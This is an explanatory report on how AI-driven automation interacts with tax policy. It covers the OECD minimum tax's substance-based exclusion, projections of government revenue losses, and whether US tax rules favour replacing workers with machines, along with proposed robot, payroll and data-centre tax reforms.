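OECD Pillars' *Substance-Based Income Exclusion* explains that the exclusion adds a percentage of the year's payroll to a percentage of the book value of tangible assets, such as buildings and machines. Both percentages fall to 5% over ten years. In 2026 they are 9.4% for payroll and 7.4% for assets.

Companies had long recorded profits in countries where they had almost no real operations, and the exclusion limits the benefit of doing so. It also roughly separates the normal return on real operations from economic rent.

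Take a group that earns $200 million in a country with a 15% corporate tax rate. It would owe $30 million, but a research credit of $12 million reduces this to $18 million, or 9% of its profit. The top-up rate is therefore 6%. The group then cuts its payroll from $100 million to $40 million by using AI. It can build a data centre in the country with $500 million of servers, or it can rent AI services from another company. The example uses the eventual 5% rates and holds profit and ordinary tax constant, so that only the exclusion changes:

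| | Before | With its own data centre | With rented AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | $100 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Tangible assets | $100 million | $600 million | $100 million |
| Profit excluded | $10 million | $32 million | $7 million |
| Top-up tax | $11.4 million | $10.1 million | $11.6 million |

The group with its own data centre pays less top-up tax than before, despite cutting most of its payroll. Wages exclude profit from the tax once, but an asset does so every year until it has lost its value. For example, $1 million in wages excludes $50,000 of profit, while a $1 million server that loses its value evenly over five years excludes about $125,000 in total.

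### The 2026 changes to the minimum tax

The top-up tax can cancel much of the benefit of a research credit, because the credit lowers the company's effective tax rate. Governments agreed in January 2026 to limit this effect. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) lets a group choose to treat the tax saved by certain incentives as tax paid. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) gives the US research credit as an example of a protected incentive.

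The amount is capped at 5.5% of either the group's payroll in the country or the yearly depreciation of its tangible assets there, whichever is higher. Groups can instead choose, for five years, a cap of 1% of the assets' book value, according to Bloomberg Tax's *New OECD Rules Impact Tax Incentive Design for Global Businesses*. The 1% cap would suit buildings, which lose value slowly, but servers lose value so quickly that 5.5% of their depreciation is usually higher than 1% of their book value.

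Suppose the original assets in the example depreciate by $10 million a year and the servers by $100 million. Before the change, payroll sets the cap at $5.5 million, and the top-up tax falls from $11.4 million to about $6.2 million. With the data centre, depreciation sets the cap at just over $6 million, and the group pays about $5 million. With rented AI services, the lower payroll still sets the cap, at $2.2 million, and the group pays about $9.5 million. The new rule therefore increases the tax advantage of owning machines over renting AI from about $1.5 million to about $4.5 million.

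The OECD's rules protect credits for a share of a company's spending, whether on wages or equipment, and credits for each unit of physical goods or electricity it produces. A credit for each AI token would not qualify, because tokens are not physical goods. A fixed sum for each new worker, as in South Korea, might not qualify either, since it does not depend on what the company spends. The rules exclude cash grants and tax breaks that officials negotiate with one company, so most local job deals would get no protection.

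The same agreement exempts multinational groups based in countries with their own strong minimum taxes from the two rules that let other governments collect top-up tax on the groups' worldwide profits. Only the United States had met the conditions by 5 January, according to RSM (2026), an accounting network. The exemption therefore covers most of the leading AI companies. It does not cover a country's own top-up tax on profits earned there, so the Irish subsidiary of an American AI company can still owe Ireland's top-up tax, and the number of people and machines in Ireland still affects how much it owes.

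### Whether payroll is still good evidence

Payroll is hard to fake when an employer has to pay contributions on it. In India, the employer and the worker each put 12% of pay into the provident fund. A company that invented an employee on ₹15,000 a month would have to pay in ₹3,600 to claim a subsidy of ₹2,000. The fraud could still be profitable if the "employee" were a relative who later withdrew the savings, but investigators would have a name, an identity number and a bank account to trace. Such payroll records are much stronger evidence than the self-reported job numbers of American data-centre operators.

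Wages also bring more certain local benefits than imported servers do, because most employees live near their work, spend money there and pay tax on their earnings. But a large payroll does not always mean many workers. The minimum tax has no ceiling on the pay it counts, so a company can exclude as much profit for one executive paid $5 million as for a hundred workers paid $50,000 each. India's pay ceiling prevents this.

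Payroll is becoming a worse measure of research. Ten scientists who direct thousands of AI agents may test more drug candidates than a department of 200, yet under a wage-based credit their company would count as doing a twentieth of the research. A government that wants more discoveries has no reason to prefer those that took more staff. The British approach of counting both wages and computing costs suits this aim better than the American conditions from 1989.

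Counting AI services towards research credits carries risks. A company can inflate its claim by overpaying an AI provider it partly owns, while a salary at least has to go to a person who owes tax on it. The work may also be done abroad. Since 2024 Britain has restricted relief for research by overseas contractors and agency workers, but the restriction does not cover cloud services, so a London laboratory can claim for AI that runs in Virginia. This is reasonable if Britain mainly wants the resulting knowledge and companies, but wasteful if it also wants the computing industry. Britain could require providers to certify where their servers are, but a strict location rule would raise costs for laboratories in places with few data centres.

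Payroll remains the right measure for a hiring subsidy because the subsidy exists to create jobs. A company that grows without hiring should not receive it, however productive its AI is. The choice is less clear for the minimum tax. Removing payroll from the exclusion would leave only assets and increase the existing advantage for companies that own machines. Adding rented AI services would let a company exclude more profit by paying a supplier in another country, which resembles the arrangements the tax was meant to discourage.

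## How much revenue governments would lose

Estimates of AI's effect on public revenue range from a gain of about 3% for the US federal government in 2030 to a loss of 15% over ten years for an average rich country. Most of the difference comes from what economists assume about growth, who receives the income workers lose, and whether public spending keeps up with the economy.

### Revenue can rise while the deficit widens

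Under the budget identity used by Bastani and colleagues, a government's deficit widens by 1% of value added if five points of national income move from labour taxed at 40% to capital taxed at 20%.

Bastani and colleagues model the European Union using 2023 data to estimate how far income would shift and how much growth would come with it. Public services (administration, defence, education, health and social care) produce 18% of value added, and the market sector produces the rest. Judging by capital's share of each sector's income, machines do about 54% of the work in the market sector and 22% in public services. In the main scenario, AI lets machines take over another five percentage points of market work and 2.5 points of public-service work. Each newly automated task costs 20% less at first.

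The model holds tax rates fixed and assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work. EU residents own all the capital, and pensions and other cash benefits grow in step with the economy. Output then rises by about 12%. Scaled to an economy that starts with €100 of value added, the results look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | €51.90 | €53.40 |
| Capital income | €48.10 | €59.20 |
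| Tax on wages, at 37% | €19.20 | €19.70 |
| Tax on capital income, at 19.6% | €9.40 | €11.60 |
| Both taxes as a share of value added | 28.6% | 27.8% |

The government collects about 9% more from these two taxes, but the economy has grown by more than 12%, so revenue from them falls by 0.8 percentage points as a share of value added.

The effect on the deficit depends on how much governments expand public services. If they expand them as much as people want, by about 11%, the deficit widens by 0.87 points. Almost all of that comes from the shift to lower-taxed income, and higher wages for teachers and nurses add less than 0.1 points. If governments instead provide the same amount of schooling and health care as before, the deficit shrinks by 1.54 points. Voters might not accept that for long, because private consumption would grow by 17%. Services could grow by 7.3% without changing the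 deficit.

A deficit increase of 0.87 points is about two-thirds of the rise in age-related public spending that the European Commission projects for the EU between 2022 and 2070.

Automating public services faster does not reduce the deficit in the model if governments let those services grow with demand. The deficit widens by 0.83 points when AI automates only market work, and by 0.92 points when it automates market work and public services equally. Cheaper services save money, but all the additional income goes to owners of capital, who pay less tax on it. AI that helps teachers and doctors do more work without replacing them does reduce the deficit.

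Governments could save more on cash benefits than the 0.87 points of value added they would lose elsewhere. These benefits amount to 17.6% of value added in the EU. In the main scenario, their share would fall by about 2.0 points if governments raised them only in line with prices, and by 1.5 points if they raised them in line with wages. Under either rule, though, pensioners would get at most 2.8% more in an economy that had grown by over 12%.

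### Differences between countries

Countries lose more when they tax labour much more heavily than capital. Bastani and colleagues apply the same amount of automation to all 27 EU members:

| Country | Labour tax rate minus capital tax rate | Change in deficit if services follow demand | Change in deficit if services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 29 points | +1.43 | −0.98 |
| Italy | 24 points | +1.20 | −1.28 |
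| Sweden | 23 points | +1.10 | −1.65 |
| Germany | 18 points | +0.86 | −1.30 |
| France | 12 points | +0.59 | −1.93 |
| Netherlands | 7 points | +0.42 | −2.53 |

France taxes labour heavily, but it also has the highest capital tax rate in the EU by this measure, so it loses less than Germany when income shifts from labour to capital. Greece ranks second to Slovakia, with an increase of 1.38 points, but its rank depends heavily on how the model classifies self-employment income. The model counts all of it as capital income, and Greece has many self-employed people. When Bastani and colleagues treat two-thirds of it as wages, Greece drops to 23rd place.

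### When foreign investors own the machines

The shift widens deficits more if the new capital belongs to people abroad. If foreign investors finance all the capital that AI adds and pay tax on their income only where they live, the deficit of the EU as a whole widens by 2.9 points of value added, whether or not governments hold services fixed. Residents' income then grows only through wages, and governments lose both the capital tax and the consumption tax on the income that goes abroad.

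If European governments could tax that income where the machines operate, the deficit would widen by only 0.8 points when services follow demand and 0.2 points when they stay fixed. The right to tax foreign owners would therefore be worth 2 to 3% of value added a year, more than the whole effect of automation in the main scenario. This calculation assumes that investors would not demand higher returns to make up for the tax.

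The largest estimated losses come from the Windfall Trust's simulation of an average OECD country, in which Ieong and colleagues run six scenarios of AI displacing workers. Total tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat under the most favourable assumptions and falls by up to 15% under the least favourable. Including support for displaced workers makes the net effect on the budget worse, with declines of up to 28%.

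OECD countries collect on average about a third of their national output in tax, so losing 15% of that revenue over a decade would average about 5% of output a year. The loss would grow over the decade. If it rose by the same amount every year, a 15% loss over the ten years would mean a loss of about 27% in the tenth year. The 15% figure is best read as the result of several things going wrong together. Ieong and colleagues do not present these results as predictions, and they offer an interactive simulator in which readers can change the assumptions.

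### New jobs and the price of AI

RAND's four scenarios differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices or must sell at close to cost. Price and Suresh apply these scenarios to a hypothetical economy in which AI does all the work and to a transition in which it displaces 10% of the workforce.

A simplified calculation for the 10% case shows how the two questions interact. Suppose the federal government collects $5.4 trillion, two-thirds of it from wages, and taxes profits at half the rate it taxes wages. The displaced workers earn average pay, and under monopoly pricing all of that pay becomes domestic profit:

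| | AI at monopoly prices | AI at cost |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find equally well-paid jobs | +$180 billion a year | No change |
| Displaced workers find no jobs | −$180 billion a year | −$360 billion a year |

Price and Suresh expect worse results than these. Even if displaced workers found jobs at similar pay, they write, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession, presumably because people pay little tax while they look for work. The losses in the table would more than double if the displaced workers earned twice the average wage. The at-cost column also leaves out the profits that established firms would lose if cheap AI undercut them.

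Cheap AI could also reduce revenue by pushing down prices across the economy. Incomes in dollars could then fall even if people produced and consumed as much as before, and tax revenue would fall with them. Federal debt would stay the same in dollars, so a 5% fall in prices would raise it from 101% of GDP to 106% without any new borrowing. Price and Suresh suggest that the central bank or Congress could support spending to stop a spiral of falling prices and incomes, but warn that doing so might add to the debt.

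In November, RAND published a shorter account of this work, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026). It puts labour's share of federal revenue at about two-thirds, compared with 84% in the August report. It also estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest. Spread evenly, that is at most 1% of hours a year. A budget could absorb a loss spread over 15 years much more easily than the same loss within two or three.

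### American projections of revenue and debt

The most optimistic of the main revenue estimates comes from Iselin and Nunn at the Yale Budget Lab. They calculate that if AI raised economic growth to 3.3% a year, federal revenue in 2030 could be up to $216 billion (3.3%) above the CBO's forecast. The gain would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, so the shift towards capital reduces revenue by roughly $200 billion a year. If AI raised growth only slightly, revenue in 2030 would hardly change.

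Axios points out that $216 billion is only a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit the CBO expects for 2030. The $216 billion could be larger if AI widened the gap between high and low earners, because income tax is progressive. But the estimate covers only revenue, not spending on any new help for displaced workers. An earlier Budget Lab report, covered by Fortune (2026), found that higher interest payments on the debt would offset part of the gain from faster growth.

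*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) looks ten years ahead and covers government spending as well as revenue. It estimates that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the yearly deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. More than half of that improvement could disappear if the rise came from AI, because income would move to capital, displaced workers would claim more support, and interest rates would rise. Rivalry with other countries over AI could also push up defence spending, and better medicine would let people live longer and draw their pensions for more years. The growth rate still matters more than any of these factors in the model. The libertarian magazine *Reason* (2026) similarly expects only about $1 trillion a year in net new revenue by 2036, even in an optimistic scenario.

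Dynan and colleagues follow federal debt for 30 years in four scenarios:

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer workers | Who receives the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to existing income |
| 2 | 0.5 points | None | Workers and owners in the top fifth |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 2% | Workers and owners in the top fifth |
| 4 | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

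In Scenario 1, the economy after three decades is about 16% larger than the CBO projects, and debt is about 136% of GDP instead of 175%. Higher tax revenue accounts for only two points of that 39-point difference. The combined effect of a larger GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt accounts for seven, and spending that grows more slowly than the economy accounts for the other 30.

Part of that slow growth comes from the law. A new pension reflects wages at the time, but after retirement it rises only with prices. If AI doubled everyone's pay, people who had already retired would get none of the increase. The rest comes from assumptions about how Congress behaves. Spending that Congress sets each year, on defence, transport, education and much else, is projected to fall from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

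Dynan and colleagues doubt that this would happen. Non-defence spending of this kind has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, and defence spending has shown none for three decades. If Congress kept all non-interest spending at its projected share of GDP, Scenario 1 would lower the debt by only about nine points of GDP. Interest rates could also be higher or lower than expected. If they did not rise, debt would be another 12 points lower.

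Job losses do little harm to the budget in Scenario 3, because Dynan and colleagues assume that the economy grows as fast as in Scenario 2. The people who keep their jobs work longer hours or become more skilled, and their extra pay replaces the pay that others lost. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, a column on the same scenarios, says that job losses might have no automatic effect on the budget beyond the effects of growth and inequality, though they would put pressure on Congress to spend more. This conclusion follows from the assumption about growth, but in RAND's scenarios without new jobs, no extra pay replaces the lost pay.

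### What earlier automation did to tax revenue

The labour share of the world's corporate income fell by about five points between 1975 and 2012, according to research cited by Bastani and colleagues. At the EU's present tax rates, a fall of that size would reduce tax revenue by about 0.9% of value added, or less than 0.03% a year when spread over 37 years. Governments had time to make up such a loss through small changes in tax rates. The main EU scenario involves about as much displacement, but the model has no timescale for it.

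Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis looked for a direct effect of automation on taxes in 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. Up to 2007, the spread of industrial robots reduced both incomes and tax revenue, and the tax burden shifted from capital towards goods. Computers and communications technology reduced employment but raised wages and total labour income, and the tax burden shifted from capital to labour. After 2008, neither technology had a clear effect on taxes.

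This is the closest historical test of the models, and it supports the concern about automation for only one technology in one period. The computer results are probably the better precedent for AI that assists office workers, and the robot results for AI that replaces them. Neither is a close match, because industrial robots affected a small part of the workforce, mostly in manufacturing, and the financial crisis makes the years after 2008 hard to interpret.

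### Why some estimates show gains and others losses

Some of the disagreement comes from not separating revenue in dollars from revenue as a share of GDP. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), economists at the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describe an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points out that GDP in 2030 is then 32.4% higher than without AI, while labour's share drops from 60% to 45.2%, so total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been.

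Suppose a government taxes labour at 20% and capital at 10%. Without AI, it collects $16 from every $100 of GDP. In the extreme scenario, that $100 grows to $132.40 and the government collects about $19.20. Revenue rises 20% in dollars but falls from 16% to 14.5% of GDP. That would easily pay for today's services, but not for services that grew as fast as the economy. If all the additional capital income went abroad untaxed, revenue would stay at $16.

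Growth can make up for a large fall in the labour share. *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares growth of 5% a year with AI to 2% without it. After ten years at the higher rate, labour's share could fall from 60% to about 45% before workers as a group earned less than they would have without AI. At 10% growth, it could fall to about 28%. ITIF's threshold of 21% is even lower, partly because it compares revenue with today's level. These calculations apply to total pay, and therefore to the wage tax base, but not to a country that loses the jobs without getting the growth.

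Changing a single assumption can double an estimate or reverse its sign:

| Estimate | Result | Changed assumption | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues: EU deficit, services follow demand | +0.87 points | Services stay fixed | −1.54 points |
| Bastani and colleagues: EU deficit, services stay fixed | −1.54 points | Foreign investors own the new capital and pay tax at home | +2.9 points |
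| Iselin and Nunn: US revenue in 2030 | +$216 billion | Labour and capital keep their shares | About +$430 billion |
| Dynan and colleagues: US debt after 30 years, Scenario 1 | −39 points | Non-interest spending keeps its share of GDP | About −9 points |

Income tax revenue could fall at first and recover later, even if the long-run estimate is right. Bastani and colleagues' 12% growth requires firms to increase their capital by nearly a quarter, which takes years. They also calculate what happens if AI can do the additional tasks but the amount of capital has not yet changed. Displaced workers compete for the remaining work, wages drop by more than 9%, and output rises by only 0.6%. In the €100 economy, the two income taxes would then raise about €27.70, roughly 3% less than before. The deficit widens by 0.47 points if services follow demand, which is less than in the long run because lower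 wages make public services cheaper.

### Which statistics would show the direction

In the United States, a loss of revenue from taxes on wages would show up first in the monthly figures for withheld tax. If withheld tax grew more slowly than GDP while corporate tax grew faster, the income that workers lost would probably be turning into domestic profit, as in RAND's monopoly scenarios. If both grew more slowly than GDP, employers' savings on wages might be going to customers or foreign suppliers. Expensing can distort the corporate tax figures, so profits in the national accounts are a useful check.

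Prices and profit margins help distinguish those last two possibilities. Falling prices for legal work, accounting and software would suggest that competition is passing the savings to customers. High profit margins at AI companies would suggest the opposite. A European finance ministry should also watch the country's payments for foreign computer services and intellectual property, which appear in its balance-of-payments statistics.

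Unemployment figures do not show whether displaced workers recover their pay. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends frequent data on how firms use AI and better tracking of people who change jobs. Employers already report wages to the states each quarter for unemployment insurance, and these reports could show what a person earned before and after a layoff.

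A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would collect figures on jobs lost to AI, but it has stalled in committee, according to Columbia Gorge News. A critic quoted there said that efforts to find out why people lost their jobs are "generally not very successful". A revenue forecast depends less on the cause of a job loss than on whether the person's pay recovers.

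The record federal receipts of 2026 are so far consistent with the scenarios in which growth adds more revenue than the shift of income from labour to capital removes. But this is weak evidence, because the labour share fell too little over the past year for the lost revenue to be noticeable in the monthly receipts.

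## Whether tax rules already push firms to replace workers

Economists who estimate how much tax revenue governments will lose to AI usually assume a certain amount of automation and calculate its effect on taxes. But taxes may also affect how much firms automate. An employer owes payroll tax on wages but not on software, so it can cut its tax bill by replacing a worker with software, even if the software does the job no better.

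### A worker, an AI service and a server

Suppose an employee earns $100,000 and an AI service at the same price would do the work equally well. The employer pays 7.65% payroll tax on the salary, so the employee costs $7,650 more. Both costs are deductible, which reduces the difference to about $6,000 after 21% corporate tax. The employer could also spend $100,000 on servers and run a model itself:

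| What the employer pays for | Cost before corporate tax | Cost after corporate tax |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | $107,650 | $85,000 |
| An AI service | $100,000 | $79,000 |
| Servers, with expensing | $100,000 | $79,000 |
| Servers, without expensing | $100,000 | $81,600 |

The last row assumes that the employer deducts the servers over the standard five-year schedule for computers and discounts later tax savings at 8% a year. Expensing is worth $2,600 in this example, less than half as much as avoiding payroll tax. At a 2% discount rate, it would be worth about $700. An employer that rents AI does not use expensing itself, but its provider does and may pass on some of the benefit through lower fees.

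Congress allowed full expensing of most equipment from 2018 to 2022 and then began to phase it out. The July 2025 tax law made full expensing permanent, along with immediate deductions for research costs and a looser limit on interest deductions, according to *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Brownstein.

Wamhoff and colleagues illustrate the bias towards machines with a business that spends $500,000 over ten years on either a machine or an employee. The business can deduct the whole cost of the machine in the first year, but deducts the employee's pay year by year. This comparison is misleading if the business pays cash for the machine, because the business then also spends the $500,000 in the first year. If it borrows the money, it gets the deduction long before it has made most of the loan payments.

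Deductible interest can turn expensing into a subsidy. Suppose a firm buys $1 million of AI chips, which earn money for one year and are then worthless. Expensing saves it $210,000 of tax at once, so it borrows only $790,000. At 8% interest, it owes the lender $853,200 a year later. If the chips bring in $1,063,200, the firm deducts its $63,200 of interest, pays 21% tax on the remaining $1 million and has $853,200 left to repay the lender. The firm breaks even on chips that earn 6.3%, although the lender charges 8%, because the government has in effect lent it $210,000 without interest. Large firms can deduct net interest only up to 30% of a measure of their earnings, which limits the subsidy.

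### The 2020 estimate of excess automation

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure the bias. They defined the effective tax rate on a machine as the return it earns minus the return its investors keep after all taxes, divided by the return it earns. They calculated this rate separately for shares and debt, for different kinds of business, and for software, equipment and buildings. Under their method, when a corporation finances a machine with shares and fully expenses it, the only tax left is the shareholders' personal tax. When the corporation borrows, the rate can be negative. They put bondholders' average tax rate at 16.8%, so the lender in the example keeps about 6.7% on a machine that earns 6.3%, an effective rate of about −5%.

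For labour, they combined the 15.3% payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10%, and valued a dollar of benefits such as health insurance at 65 cents to the worker. This gave a tax rate of 25.5%, or 33.5% including the welfare payments people lose when they take a job. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. Faster deductions explained about half of the decline between 2000 and the 2010s.

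Their model ranks tasks by how much better people are at them than machines. Firms automate up to the task at which a person and a machine cost the same. A higher tax on wages moves that point, so machines take over tasks that people could do with fewer resources. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation". An employer who replaces the $107,650 worker with a $107,000 machine gains $650 a year before corporate tax. If the worker finds no other job, the Treasury loses about $28,500 a year in wage taxes.

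To find better tax rates, they estimated how strongly people and investors respond to tax. They assumed that people work 0.7% more, and that investors supply 0.65% more capital, when they keep 1% more of the return. They also assumed that losing a job costs a worker 15% of earnings, a loss the employer ignores. On these assumptions, the best rates are about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. They compared this reform with taxes aimed at automation itself:

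| Change from the tax rates of the 2010s | Employment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Labour tax of 18.2%, capital tax of 26.7% | +4.0% | +0.8 points |
| Automation tax of 10.15%, other taxes unchanged | +1.1% | +1.9 points |
| Automation tax of 12.9%, capital tax cut to 8.4% | +1.6% | +2.4 points |

The 4% gain in employment comes with a 4.1% reduction in the range of automated tasks. Even so, the whole reform would benefit people only as much as a 0.38% rise in consumption, because they would work more to earn the extra income.

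With an automation tax of 10.15%, firms automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than 10.15%. The tax would stop a firm from buying the $107,000 machine but not the $30,000 AI service, which cuts the cost by 72%. Taxes therefore affect the decision most while AI costs about as much as a worker. As AI gets cheaper, more firms would replace workers even under a neutral tax system.

Under this method, the 5% rate is probably still a fair estimate for current law. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated it as if firms expected full expensing to last, and Congress has since made full expensing permanent.

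### The reply that capital is not undertaxed

The Tax Foundation's Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, agrees with Cato's Michel that expensing only gives machines the tax treatment wages already get. On this view, making a firm spread its deductions over several years penalizes investment. The table supports them, because with expensing, the server and the AI service cost the same after tax, and only payroll tax makes the employee more expensive.

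Michel argues that even payroll tax does not deter hiring much, because workers bear nearly all of it. If Congress abolished the employer's half and an employee's salary rose from $100,000 to $107,650, the employer would have no new reason to prefer a person to a machine. This argument is weaker at the minimum wage, where the employer cannot lower pay to offset the tax. Acemoglu and colleagues' argument holds even if workers bear the tax, because it depends on the gap between what the employer pays and what the worker keeps. That gap leads some people to turn down jobs they would otherwise take.

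The two sides' figures for the tax on capital differ partly because they measure different investments. If a firm pays cash for the $1 million of chips and earns only its normal return, expensing leaves it with no net corporate tax. If the chips bring in $1.5 million, the firm pays about 18% of its profit in tax.

| Estimate | Labour | Capital | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 25.5% | 5% | Typical wages; new equipment and software after 2017 |
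| US Treasury, cited by Michel | 17% | – | Average federal tax on labour |
| Kyle Pomerleau, cited by Michel | – | Mid-20s to mid-30s | Average rates by type of business and financing, published in 2022 |
| Top federal rates | 40.8% | About 40% | Highest earners; corporate profits paid out to them |

The tax rate that matters for so-so automation is the rate on a new machine that barely breaks even. The average rate, which includes tax on rents, is better for estimating how much revenue the government recovers when income moves from wages to profits. Michel's 40% therefore does not rebut the claim about automation, and Acemoglu and colleagues' 5% does not show that AI companies with large profits would pay almost nothing.

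Expensing lowers tax now and raises it later. Eric Zwick, a tax economist who commented on the 2020 paper, worried that its calculation did not fully count the later payments. Robert Hall objected to the paper's figure for how strongly investors respond to tax. Hall suggested that if they responded without limit, the best capital tax would be around 10%, about what Acemoglu and colleagues say equipment faced in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that the best studies put the response at around 0.7, but called the evidence noisy. Of the paper's two main findings, the gap in tax rates is therefore better supported than the figure for excess automation.

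Watson and ITIF (2020) share Michel's view that taxes on capital hold down wages. Michel cites a review in which 1% more capital per worker raises wages by about 3%, roughly ten times what standard models imply. A more plausible study, cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, found that workers bear about 35% of state corporate taxes.

Studies of earlier expensing found little sign that it reduced total employment. In one study, counties whose industries benefited most gained 3.3% in investment and 2% in jobs relative to those that benefited least, with no change in wages. Another found that firms that bought more equipment hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. These firms bought ordinary machinery and computers, so AI that can do skilled office work could have a different effect.

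### When a tax on automation makes sense

Acemoglu and colleagues accept the Diamond–Mirrlees argument against taxing businesses' inputs, but only when labour and capital taxes are already optimal. Other economists have looked for a reason to tax robots when governments cannot compensate the people robots make worse off.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that a robot tax can be justified when some workers can no longer change occupation. A 55-year-old bookkeeper may be unable to start a new occupation, while an 18-year-old student can still choose nursing. The tax supports the bookkeeper's pay until retirement. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains that the best rate falls to zero as such workers retire and new ones choose occupations knowing which jobs machines can do. The case for a zero rate is weaker if AI keeps taking over new occupations, because the student may also choose one that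 AI later learns to do.

Costinot and Werning justify a small robot tax by its effect on inequality. If robots lower the pay of people who already earn little, a tax on robots can narrow the pay gap, so the government can rely less on high income taxes, which discourage work. Raising the robot tax further reduces output more, so the best rate stays modest, and it can fall as automation spreads.

AI may affect better-paid workers instead. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) notes that earlier automation widened wage gaps between routine and other workers, while AI seems to narrow them. In its model, a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs, presumably because the tax supports office pay and so keeps office workers in the jobs they do better.

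*The AI Layoff Trap* gives a different reason, that displaced workers stop buying things. Suppose ten equal firms sell to the same households. Automating a task saves a firm $50, but the lost wages reduce the ten firms' combined income by $30. The firm itself loses only $3 of that, so it automates too much. A tax of $27 per task would make it bear the full cost. The formula is:

tax per task = lost demand × (1 − 1 / number of firms)

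This holds only if displaced workers find no similar work and nobody else spends the money the firm saves. A central bank could also cut interest rates to support spending, which would reduce the need for a tax.

The abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026) argues against any fixed AI tax, because a tax designed for AI that replaces workers does great harm if AI turns out to make them more productive. Choi and Connell would first equalise taxes on labour and capital, then add a national sales tax on AI use. An independent body would raise this tax when unemployment caused by AI rose or real wages fell, and turn it into a subsidy when wages grew. The body would have to separate the effects of AI from other causes. In 2022, for example, inflation lowered real wages, and a simple wage rule would have raised the tax on AI.

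### Cutting payroll tax

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford suggests correcting the imbalance between taxes on workers and machines instead of introducing a tax on computing power, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Restrepo, who helped write the 2020 paper, also has doubts about such a tax, because it would slow uses such as drug discovery and weather forecasting. An automation tax would in theory spare these uses, but the tax authority would have to know which tasks people could still do about as cheaply as machines.

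The government could cut payroll taxes without such knowledge, but abolishing the employer's half would cost about $900 billion a year, a sixth of federal receipts, and leave Social Security and Medicare short of money. Most of the benefit would go to jobs that machines were not about to take. If wages rose by the full amount of the cut, as Michel's argument implies, employers would save nothing and have no new reason to keep staff.

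Lawrence Katz, a labour economist who also commented on the paper, would target subsidies at the workers most at risk of being replaced. That would cost less, but officials would have to predict which occupations AI will affect. A subsidy for low-paid workers would miss the lawyers and software developers whose jobs bring in the most tax.

### Denying expensing to data centres

Acemoglu told Brookings that ending the tax distortions would remove "artificial incentives, created by bonus depreciation, to adopt less-than-worthwhile automation". Bonus depreciation is the formal name for the rule that allows expensing. Wamhoff and colleagues want to repeal expensing for all equipment and limit deductions for interest. South Korea's cut to its tax credit for automation equipment offers some support for this approach. An evaluation cited in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests the cut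 may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

The plans in Congress are narrower. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would deny full expensing to data centres that use at least a fifth of their capacity for AI, unless they meet a high environmental standard. In August, Senator Ron Wyden's Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee published a broader plan, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). It would end full expensing for all new data centres, along with tax breaks for investment in poor areas and for property trusts. Wyden's draft legislation, released on 23 October, would also remove data centres' research credits, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

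Wyden would add a tax at a "low single-digit" rate on data-centre operators' gross receipts to fund help for workers. It would exempt small local operators and most companies' own IT departments. For all but the largest companies, it would also exempt the share of a data centre's equipment that dates from before 2024. A company that runs its own AI in its own data centre has no receipts from the computing, so the August plan would tax the largest operators on at least their costs plus a profit margin.

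These plans would do little to save jobs. Suppose half of a $30,000 AI fee pays a data-centre operator for its servers. If the operator lost expensing, the price of that half would rise by about 3.3%, or $500, and a 3% receipts tax would add roughly another $500. The combined increase of roughly $1,000 would matter little to an employer who saves $77,650 by replacing a worker. The plans would also leave expensing in place for warehouse robots, which replace workers directly.

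In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. It would raise $6.9 billion in the first year but reduce revenue from 2034, because companies would still deduct the full cost of their equipment, but later. They expect the bill to shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. They object more strongly to Wyden's receipts tax. An operator with $100 million of receipts and $90 million of costs would pay $4 million under a 4% tax, or 40% of its profit. With $98 million of costs, the tax would be twice its profit. Such an operator might close or move abroad, while the largest companies could absorb the tax.

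In a commentary that Leddy quotes, Cato's Scott Lincicome predicts that companies would build data centres without any subsidies.

### Taxing layoffs

A layoff tax would charge employers directly for replacing workers. Irwin and colleagues list a tax on layoffs caused by automation among earlier proposals for robot taxes.

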